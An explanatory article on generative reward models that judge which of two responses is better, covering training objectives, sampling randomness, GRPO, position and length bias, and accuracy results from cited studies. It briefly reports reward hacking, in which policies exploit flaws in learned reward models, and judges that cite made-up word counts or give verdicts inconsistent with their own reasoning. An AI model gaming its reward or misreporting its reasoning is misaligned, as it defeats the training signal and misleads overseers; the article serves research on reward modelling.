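# How reliable are generative reward models when they judge which of two responses is better?

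## What is a generative reward model, and why is it asked to compare two responses?

A generative reward model is a language model that evaluates other language models' responses in writing. It reads a prompt and two candidate responses, usually writes out its reasoning (the reasoning trace), and ends with a verdict on which response is better. The literature often calls it a judge. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to supply the rewards used to train new models. The wording of the reasoning trace is partly random, so a judge can return opposite verdicts when it evaluates the same pair twice. A judge can also return the same wrong verdict every time.

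### What the reward is for

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Reinforcement learning can give it that tendency. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt. Each response receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with high rewards more likely. In a video game the reward comes from the rules, but for a chatbot it comes from a reward model, which developers train on human preferences (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

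Some tasks don't need a reward model. For the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI rewarded mathematical answers by checking them against the known result and computer programs by running them on test cases. It did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models' flaws during long training runs, a failure called reward hacking. But no test case can check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that work on checkable rewards had mostly been limited to mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where well-structured reference answers exist. Where no such check is available, a reward model can substitute for human opinion, but the policy also learns from the model's mistakes. DeepSeek-AI used reward models for its remaining tasks, but only in the last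 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because more steps risked reward hacking.

### One number, or a verdict in words

The older design is the discriminative reward model. It takes a prompt and one response and outputs one number. Developers train it on pairs in which a person has marked the better response, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers the first is

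$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the pairs. If the model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, the formula gives the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Once trained, the model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, uses this separate scoring to distinguish reward models of this type from judges that see both responses together.

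A generative reward model gives its judgment by generating text, as an ordinary language model does. A typical prompt, from *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), contains two responses to a user's input and an instruction to return "A" if the first is better and "B" if the second is. In the simplest version, the model answers with just that letter, and training raises the probability of the letter that matches the human label. If the model assigns internal scores $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ to the two letters, and no other outputs are considered, the probability of "A" is $\sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$, which is close to Bradley and Terry's formula. But a discriminative model computes the first response's score, $r_1$, without using the second response, whereas $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ each depend on both responses.

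To produce longer text, the model repeats one step. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This is sampling. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how much chance enters:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

For two tokens with scores 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.5 gives 88% and 12%, and a temperature of 2 gives 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and in principle it produces the same text on every run. Lambert calls a temperature of zero a common trick for reducing the variance of judges' ratings.

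In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A judge might compare the two responses on accuracy, then on completeness, and then give its verdict. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one, so chance early in the reasoning can affect the verdict. A discriminative model generates no text, so it doesn't have this source of variation.

### Why compare

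The training data already consist of comparisons, and comparing two responses also avoids a problem with absolute scores. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. It therefore does little to make a score of 3 on one prompt mean the same as a score of 3 on another. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) makes this its main argument for a judge that compares pairs, which only has to pick the better response without placing either on a common scale.

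Comparing responses in pairs has two drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, so 8 responses make 28 pairs and 16 make 120. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also need scores, which a list of verdicts doesn't directly provide. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one model of each kind on the same preference data, starting from the same small language model. The generative one was clearly better at picking the preferred response from a pair. They then used each model to provide the reward for training a policy, taking the probability of the verdict letter as the generative model's score. Most of that lead disappeared, with the resulting policies scoring 31.4% and 30.5% on AlpacaEval2, a chatbot benchmark. They conclude that generative models are suited to ranking and not scoring. The experiment supports a slightly narrower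 conclusion, that the probability of a verdict letter is a poor measure of how much better one response is, because the score already came from a comparison with a reference response.

### Early history, 2023 to 2024

The practice began as a cheap way to test chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted existing models such as GPT-4, with no special training, to compare two answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. The researchers also considered having the judge grade one answer at a time, which is cheaper, but warned that such grades may miss subtle differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

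Two papers in 2024 turned the prompted judge into a trained reward model. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to reason about a single solution to a problem and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. Different reasoning traces gave different probabilities of "Yes" for the same solution, so they averaged the probability over 32 traces to get a score. Using this score to choose among candidate solutions raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

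Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) did the same for pairs in *Generative Reward Models*. On reasoning problems resembling the training data, the discriminative models were right about 94% of the time and the best generative model 90.2%. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a separate collection of labelled pairs, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than random guessing, while the generative model reached 87.2%. Wang, Gan and colleagues later also found that the discriminative model was more accurate on familiar data and the generative one on unfamiliar data. They suspect that a strong language model overfits when it only has to map a response to a number. Mahan and colleagues' generative figures come from majority votes over 32 runs, so they overstate the accuracy a user gets from asking once.

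Methods have since moved from prompting to fine-tuning on example judgments, and then to training the judge with reinforcement learning, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Whether generative models now lead depends on the test. According to Lambert's textbook, they still trail on reward-model benchmarks. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues compare their own 8-billion-parameter generative model with discriminative models, the strongest of which has 27 billion parameters. That model beats theirs by 93.8% to 87.2% on RewardBench, but the generative model wins by 75.7% to 67.3% on RM-Bench, which penalises models swayed by style.

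### How a reward becomes an update

Many of the experiments with judges train the policy with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 16 in DeepSeek-R1's case, and every response gets a reward. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the response stands above or below its group:

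$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A response becomes more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, four responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation, dividing by four, of 0.187.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
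| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.07 |

The second response has an advantage of zero because its reward equals the average. If the first response had received 0.5 instead of 0.9, the second would have had an advantage of 1.41, even though its own reward had not changed. So an error in scoring one response changes the training signal for the others.

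Dividing by the standard deviation can make tiny reward differences, which may be only noise, count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but Lambert observes that this gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two responses succeed.

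GRPO also weakens one argument for comparing responses, which is that scores can be uncalibrated. If a discriminative model scores every response to a prompt 10 points too high, GRPO removes the error by subtracting the group's mean score. Xu and colleagues made the argument in the context of PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't subtract a group mean.

### Accuracy, repeatability and bias

A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the response that people preferred. These human labels are uncertain. People in the study by Zheng and colleagues agreed with each other only slightly more than 80% of the time, so some of a judge's apparent errors reflect disagreement among humans.

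Accuracy also measures only the verdict, not the reasoning behind it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists as an advantage of generative models that their text shows the rationale for each judgment. Chen and colleagues give a reason for caution about that rationale. When they trained a judge by rewarding only correct verdicts, its accuracy at picking the better response rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its judgments on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

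Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same prompt and the same responses in the same order. Measuring it requires repeated runs but no human labels.

Freedom from bias means that irrelevant features, such as the order or length of the responses, don't systematically affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and its verdicts were consistent for only 65% of the pairs. They also padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. These models are long out of date, but the biases are still worth knowing about.

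An example from Mahan and colleagues shows how the properties come apart. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B names sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one too many. The untrained judge in their example chose B, as the more detailed answer. Suppose that it did so on every one of ten runs:

- Correct verdict: A
- Judge's verdicts: B, B, B, B, B, B, B, B, B, B

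A judge that favors detail can pick the same wrong response on every run. Greedy decoding would not help, because it removes the randomness from the reasoning trace but not the preference for detail. More generally, a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. A judge that picks the right response on eight runs out of ten, whatever the pair, is 80% accurate even though its verdicts vary, while one that never changes its verdict and is right on seven pairs out of ten is 70% accurate. Zheng and colleagues faced a similar problem when they added worked examples to GPT-4's prompt. Its consistency when the order of the responses was swapped rose from 65% to 77.5%, but they kept the plain prompt for their main experiments, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

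When DeepSeek-AI used a language model to label response pairs for DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model, it needed a different precaution for each of three problems. It queried the judge four times on each pair and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance. It randomly assigned the two responses to positions A and B to counter any preference for one position. Neither step corrects a bias toward long answers, so it also made sure that the chosen and rejected responses in the final 66,000 pairs were of comparable length.

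## How does the judge arrive at a verdict?

A program assembles the judge's input from a template. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical one. It begins with instructions to act as an impartial judge and evaluate two assistants' responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. The instructions also tell the judge to think step by step and finish with the letter A or B inside answer tags. The user's conversation, Assistant A's response and Assistant B's response follow, each between a start line and an end line. The template doesn't identify the models that wrote the responses. The developer chooses which response goes into slot A, and this choice can affect the verdict if the judge favors one position.

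### One pair, step by step

For the earlier pair about ocean animals, the program copies the question and both responses into their slots, and the judge begins to write. The untrained judge chose B, but one that Mahan and colleagues had trained chose A. In its trace, the trained judge first criticizes A for lacking depth, then describes B as more detailed, and only then notes that the user asked for two species and B names three. It concludes that A is more suitable and ends with the letter A in double square brackets. Because the early remarks favor B, a run that did not count the species could easily have chosen B.

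A second program then searches the text for the letter in its brackets or tags, but sometimes finds nothing. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happened with small Qwen 3 models. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model reasoned before answering, 4–14% of its outputs, depending on the type of task, lacked a verdict in the expected format. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figure was never above 0.07%. Training can also help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes judges trained to score single responses. After the first stage of training, 5–10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because the text repeated itself or never stopped. Reinforcement learning reduced this to below 1%.

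The developer has to decide whether to count a missing verdict as an error, count it as a tie or ask again, and the choice can change a result. With reasoning, Jayarao and colleagues' smallest model was right on 46.6% of the pairs in the "Chat Hard" part of RewardBench, which they describe as worse than random. But 7% of its outputs had no readable verdict. If those counted as errors, the model was right on 50.1% of the pairs where it did give a readable verdict, which is chance level.

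### Four output formats

Judges differ in what they output, and so in how much a developer can learn about how close a call was.

| Format | Example | Information about closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | A, with a token probability of 0.55 | A number between 0 and 1 |
| Trace, then letter | Reasoning, then A | None in the letter itself |
| Trace, then grade | Reasoning, then −1 | Three levels of strength, no ties |
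| Trace, then two scores and a ranking | Reasoning, then 4 and 3, then 2 | Three levels, no ties, plus the quality of each response |

With the letter-only format, the program can get a verdict without sampling, by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, call this a classic way to get a score from a generative reward model. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 for A both give the verdict A, but the second is a much closer call. In principle these probabilities are the same on every run, but they may be badly calibrated, so a probability of 0.55 need not mean that A is right 55% of the time.

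Adding a trace changes what the probability refers to. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the responses and $t$ is a trace, the verdict probability of A is

$$P(A) = \sum_t \pi(t \mid x, y_A, y_B)\;\pi(A \mid x, y_A, y_B, t).$$

The first factor is the probability that the judge writes trace $t$, and the second is the token probability of "A" after that trace. There are too many possible traces to compute the sum exactly, so developers estimate it by running the judge repeatedly and counting verdicts. Suppose that 60% of traces argue for A and 40% for B, and that the judge writes the matching letter with a probability of 0.99. The verdict probability of A is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. After any single trace, however, the token probability is 0.99 for one of the two letters, so a single run makes this close decision look nearly certain.

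A single run therefore gives the developer only a letter and any hints in the trace. Hong and colleagues tried to use one such hint, the trace's length. They assumed that a long trace often means the comparison is ambiguous, so they reduced the reward difference between the two responses when the trace was longer.

Another version of Think-RM is trained to output a grade instead of a letter. A grade of −3 means that A is much better, −2 that it is better and −1 that it is slightly better, while 1 means that B is slightly better, 2 that it is better and 3 that it is much better. The grade gives an explicit but coarse measure of how close the judge finds the two responses. But the judge still generates the grade after a sampled reasoning trace, as it would a letter, so another run may produce a different grade.

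*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the most detailed of the four formats. The NVIDIA judge analyses both responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first response is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). A ranking of 3 means the first response is slightly better, but only the separate scores show whether both are poor (2 and 2) or excellent (5 and 5). The judge can also contradict itself by scoring the first response higher and then ranking the second as better.

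Neither scale has a value for a tie, so the judge has no way to report that it can't tell which response is better. The HelpSteer3 prompt tells it to rank one above the other even when their helpfulness scores are equal. For the training data, at least three people rated each pair from −3 to 3, and the researchers removed pairs whose three closest ratings were more than 2 points apart. They averaged the three closest ratings for each remaining pair and rounded the result. When this gave zero, meaning a tie, they left the pair out of reward model training. A judge trained on these data has therefore seen few of the pairs that people found hardest to judge.

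### Two training objectives

The older objective is to maximise the log-likelihood of the human label. For a judge that outputs only a letter, training minimises

$$-\log \pi(l \mid x, y_A, y_B),$$

where $l$ is the letter of the response that people preferred. If the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05. At 0.55 it is 0.60, and at 0.05 it is 3.00.

This loss pushes the judge's probability toward the rate at which people choose A. Suppose that, for some kind of pair, people choose A 70% of the time. A judge that always gives A a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is very large in the 30% of cases where people choose B. A judge that always gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible.

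For a judge that reasons, the loss has a second term, $-\log \pi(t \mid x, y_A, y_B)$, which teaches it to reproduce an example trace. Hong and colleagues got their examples by having QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, write ten traces for each of about 10,000 pairs. They kept the longest trace whose verdict matched the human label, and dropped the pair if none did. This left 6,000 pairs for the version that outputs letters and 4,000 for the graded version, presumably because an exact grade is harder to match. Every remaining trace leads to the label that follows it, whether the pair was easy or hard. Training on such data mainly teaches the judge to write the letter that its trace supports, so the letter's probability is no longer a good guide to how close the decision was.

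Mahan and colleagues trained a judge on its own reasoning traces. When it learned to imitate only the traces that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs, barely changed, going from 67.75% to 67.4%. Training it to prefer its successful traces over its failed ones raised accuracy to 73.9%.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example traces. The judge writes its own, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, give the usual reward, where $\hat{l}$ is the judge's sampled verdict:

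$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the judge evaluates one pair eight times, the group size Hong and colleagues used, and is right five times, GRPO gives the five correct outputs an advantage of 0.77 and the three incorrect ones −1.29. If all eight verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

This reward depends only on the verdict, so the judge never has to state a probability. On the pairs where people choose A 70% of the time, a judge that returns A with probability $q$ gets an average reward of $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, or $0.3 + 0.4q$. It gets 0.58 if it returns A 70% of the time and 0.70 if it always returns A. The judge therefore maximises its reward by treating a 70:30 question exactly like a 99:1 question, which the log-likelihood of the label would have penalised.

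Rewards for graded outputs do take some account of closeness. Hong and colleagues give 1 for the exact grade, 0.5 for a wrong grade that favors the right response, and 0 otherwise. The rule is odd around the middle of the scale. If the human grade is −1, an answer of −3 earns 0.5, while an answer of 1, which is closer, earns nothing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the distance between the judge's numbers and the human ones:

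$$R = -\left(|h_1 - h_1^*| + |h_2 - h_2^*| + |r - r^*|\right),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the helpfulness scores, $r$ is the ranking, and the starred values are the human ones. An output in the wrong format costs a further 100 points. Under this rule, a judge that ranks a pair 4 when people ranked it 3 loses only one point for picking the wrong response, the same as for misjudging the strength of a preference by one step.

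None of these rewards checks the reasoning. *S2J* shows one consequence. When models judged pairs of other models' solutions, they misjudged between 15% and 35% of the pairs whose problem they could solve themselves. Sun and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to solve each problem before judging, with half its reward for the solution and half for the verdict. This reduced the share of such misjudgments by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded the verdict alone.

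*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a second language model helped to reward the judge's rationale as well as its verdict. Scores on JudgeBench rose by more than 7% for both models tested. When only the rationale was rewarded, however, the judge gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning.

### Does reasoning make the verdicts more accurate?

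Jayarao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of judging with and without explicit reasoning. They used Qwen 3 models, which have "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes, so the same model could judge the same pairs with the same prompt in both. They tested three small models on the four parts of RewardBench and showed every pair in both orders so that a preference for one position could not inflate the results. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

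| Parameters | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Averaged over the four parts, thinking added about 10 points at every size. The gain was largest and most consistent on reasoning problems, where a judge can work out the answer itself. The gain on safety was small. A written list of criteria worked better there, raising the largest model from 84.2% to 95.3% without thinking. Thinking also introduced some new errors. On Chat Hard, the largest model judged 22.5% of pairs correctly only with thinking, and 4.0% correctly only without it.

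For that model, thinking required about 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt required about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points.

The result is better understood as a gain from reasoning at length, since non-thinking mode also involves some reasoning. The researchers estimate that the largest model in that mode used about 16% of its computation on output for chat pairs, far more than it would need to write one letter. Thinking mode used roughly four to seven times as much computation on output, depending on the task.

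RewardBench is also a weak test now. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that the best models score above 95% on it, and that some of its labels are easy to guess from formatting. In its mathematics pairs, for example, only the preferred response puts the final answer in a box.

Mahan and colleagues found an even larger gain in an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 52.25% to 67.75% on UltraFeedback and from 60.6% to 75.2% on RewardBench. But the reasoning judge's results came from majority voting, which may account for part of the improvement.

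Much of the advantage of reasoning can disappear once developers train the judges. On UltraFeedback, Mahan and colleagues' trained letter-only judge was about as accurate as their best trained reasoning judge, at 73–74%. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen 3 models that scored single responses. Before fine-tuning, reasoning usually improved the models' agreement with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. The judges that reasoned were still more useful for training a policy.

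Reasoning has a larger advantage when the test data differ from the training data. Hong and colleagues trained four reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 6,000 pairs. One was discriminative. Two wrote short explanations, one modelled on human annotators' reasons and the other on QwQ-32B's final explanations. The fourth, Think-RM, learned from QwQ-32B's much longer internal reasoning and then from reinforcement learning.

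| Reward model | Average trace on RM-Bench, in tokens | HelpSteer2 (familiar data) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | none | 75.6% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Short, human-written explanations | 102 | 81.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Short, model-written explanations | 401 | 76.1% | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| Think-RM | 1,799 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 75.1% |

On familiar data, Think-RM barely beat the judge trained on human explanations. On RM-Bench, the judges that wrote short explanations did no better than a discriminative model that outputs a single number, while Think-RM scored about 7 points higher than all three. Most of that lead came from mathematics and ordinary chat; on code, Think-RM beat the judge trained on human explanations by less than 3 points. Think-RM had already reached 75.2% on RM-Bench before reinforcement learning, so that stage was not responsible for the lead,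 though it did shorten the reasoning traces by almost half.

Asking a model to write before it decides can make its verdicts less accurate. Wang, Zeng and colleagues first trained a generative judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has no special training in reasoning. It scored only 53.4% on JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50%. A discriminative model trained from the same Llama model on the same preference data scored 68.9%. They then switched to a 49-billion-parameter version of the Llama model that NVIDIA had trained on reasoning tasks, and the generative judge scored 75.1%. That is slightly above the 73.7% of their best discriminative model, but each judgment takes more than 100 times as much computation.

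## Why can the same pair get a different verdict the second time?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes chance variation between runs from systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt's wording or the temperature, and disagreement between judge models. Only chance can change the verdict when the judge, prompt, settings and order of the responses all stay the same. Every token the judge samples can vary by chance, both in the reasoning trace and in the final letter.

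### Chance in the trace and chance in the letter

The verdict probability of A, as explained earlier, is the token probability of A averaged over all the traces the judge might write. With $\pi(t)$ for the probability of trace $t$ and $p_t$ for the token probability of A after it, the sum is

$$P(A) = \sum_t \pi(t)\,p_t.$$

*Joint Consistency* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among several answers to a problem, similarly defines a judge's preference as an average over the judge's random responses.

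Suppose 70% of reasoning traces lead to a token probability of 0.99 for A, and the other 30% lead to 0.02. The verdict probability of A is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70, but any single run shows either 0.99 or 0.02.

The law of total variance shows how much of the randomness comes from each source. If a verdict for A counts as 1 and a verdict for B as 0, the variance of the verdict is $P(A)(1-P(A))$, and it splits into two parts:

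$$P(A)\,(1-P(A)) = \underbrace{\sum_t \pi(t)\,p_t(1-p_t)}_{\text{drawing the letter}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \pi(t)\,(p_t-P(A))^2}_{\text{differences between traces}}.$$

In the example, the total variance is 0.210. Differences between traces contribute 0.198, or about 94%, and drawing the letter contributes 0.013. If the developer runs the judge twice from the beginning, the two verdicts will disagree 42% of the time, compared with less than 3% if the developer keeps the first trace and redraws only the letter. Taking the more probable letter after each sampled trace hardly helps, because 30% of the traces still lead to B.

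A judge that writes only a letter, with a token probability of 0.70 for A, has almost the same verdict probability and the same total variance. But all of its randomness comes from sampling that letter, so the developer can read the 0.70 directly and can get A on every run by always taking the more probable letter.

Different traces can produce the same verdict. *The Stability Trap* (2026) examined judges that checked whether a text followed its instructions. On word limits, more than 99% of the verdicts agreed across runs, but the judges justified them with different made-up word counts, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another. Different counts change the verdict only if they fall on opposite sides of the limit. In the formula, differences between traces matter only when they change $p_t$.

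A more consequential difference is the standard the judge applies. It may emphasize accuracy in one trace and level of detail in another, which may favor different responses. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether shifting standards contribute to inconsistency by having the judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. This reduced the judge's inconsistency by 16.1%, which suggests that shifting standards are one cause but leaves most of the inconsistency unexplained. The researchers compared verdicts on the same pair in opposite orders, so their measure includes position bias as well as chance.

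### How reasoning changes the token probabilities

The most detailed evidence on these probabilities comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* by Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025). The four judges were GPT-4o, two small general-purpose models (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for evaluation. They tested the judges on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, scored two together, or chose the better of two. The judges did each task with and without first writing a short explanation.

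Weighting every possible output of the judge by its probability (the mean) was more accurate than using only its most probable output (the mode) in 92 of 120 cases.

When a judge scores responses, using the mean of its score distribution helps because it breaks ties. Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with 60% probability and an 8 with 40%, and another a 7 with 90% and an 8 with 10%. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 7.1. When the judges scored RewardBench responses separately without reasoning, the most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those ties, the mean was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the less probable scores contained useful information.

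When a judge chooses between two letters, the mean and the mode always favor the same response within a single run. They can differ here because the researchers showed every pair in both orders and combined the results. Suppose a judge gives a response a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The mode picks a different response in each order, which counts as a tie, but the first response's average probability is 0.65, so the mean favors it. For Llama with reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 68.9% to 74.2%.

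The researchers also measured the standard deviation of the probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report it for two judges, GPT-4o and Llama, and reasoning lowered it for both in every format. The table shows the results for choosing the better of two responses, with accuracy calculated from the mean.

| Judge | Benchmark | Spread without reasoning | Spread with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
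|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.002 | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 0.114 | 0.012 | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 0.318 | 0.215 | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 0.331 | 0.186 | 76.5% | 80.0% |

If GPT-4o were completely certain about some pairs and gave each letter a probability of 0.5 on the rest, its average spread of 0.065 on RewardBench would correspond to 13% of pairs being coin tosses. With reasoning, the figure would be 0.4%, so the letter is almost predetermined once GPT-4o has written its explanation. For Llama, the equivalent figures are 64% without reasoning and 43% with it, so its letter remains much less predictable than GPT-4o's even after reasoning.

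This does not show that GPT-4o's verdicts become more repeatable. Wang, Zhang and Choi used greedy decoding for the reasoning, so they got only one trace for each pair in each order. The spread they measured is the uncertainty about the verdict letter after that trace, which accounts for only 6% of the variance in the earlier example.

The measurement can miss how much a judge's verdict varies from one trace to another. One imaginary judge gives A a token probability of 0.99 after every trace it might write. Another is the judge from the earlier example, for which 30% of traces lead to B. If greedy decoding gives the second judge a trace that favors A, both judges will show a token probability of 0.99 and the same narrow spread. But if the developer samples new traces, two runs of the first judge will disagree about 2% of the time, and two runs of the second will disagree 42% of the time.

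The researchers attribute this to a judge losing its initial uncertainty when it commits to one reasoning trace. That could happen because the reasoning settles the question or because the judge happened to start with one line of reasoning rather than another. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they say they did not study combining many reasoning runs.

Their measurements of position bias offer an indirect clue. For each pair, they turned the token probabilities into a preference score between 0 and 1 and compared the scores from the two orders. A gap of 0 means the order made no difference, and a gap of 1 means the judge completely reversed its preference. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average gap was almost the same with reasoning (0.086) as without it (0.087), but the average squared gap was 0.083 with reasoning and only 0.037 without.

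Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but shrinks everything between them. With reasoning, the average gap and the average squared gap are nearly equal, so almost all the gaps must have been close to 0 or 1. The order of the responses made little or no difference on most pairs, but on roughly one pair in twelve it reversed GPT-4o's preference almost completely. Without reasoning, the average gap was the same, but more of it came from partial shifts. Although these reversals were caused by the order of the responses rather than by chance, they show that a judge can be nearly certain after one reasoning trace and nearly certain of the opposite after another.

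Reasoning improved accuracy in every test that asked for the better of two responses, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. Besides the gains in the table, it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 59.1% to 63.9% for Mistral and from 48.8% to 69.7% for Prometheus. Both models also improved on MT-Bench. The study is critical of reasoning in judges, but its results mostly support using it for this task, at least with small models.

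When the judges gave scores, however, and the researchers used the mean score, leaving out reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. For judges that scored one response at a time, leaving it out raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean, but by only 1.4 with the most probable score. This suggests that reasoning removes useful information about close calls that only the mean reflects.

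Reasoning can make a model's judgements more accurate but less well calibrated. On MT-Bench, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better response from 85.9% to 87.3%. But the average squared error of its preference scores, which also penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.101 to 0.136. For Llama, reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration.

### Does reasoning make verdicts more random?

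Whether reasoning makes a verdict less repeatable depends partly on how the judge's letter would be chosen without it. Suppose the judge gives A a token probability of 0.70 and B 0.30. If the developer always takes the more probable letter, the verdict is A on every run, and adding a sampled reasoning trace can only make it less repeatable. If the developer samples the letter, two runs disagree 42% of the time without reasoning, and reasoning could raise or lower that figure.

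If a judge picks response A with probability $P(A)$, two runs on the same pair disagree with probability $2P(A)(1-P(A))$, which peaks at 50% when $P(A)$ is 0.5. Reasoning that makes the judge more accurate can therefore make its verdicts either more or less repeatable. If it raises the probability of the correct verdict from 0.7 to 0.9, disagreement between runs falls from 42% to 18%, but if it raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.5, disagreement grows from 18% to 50%.

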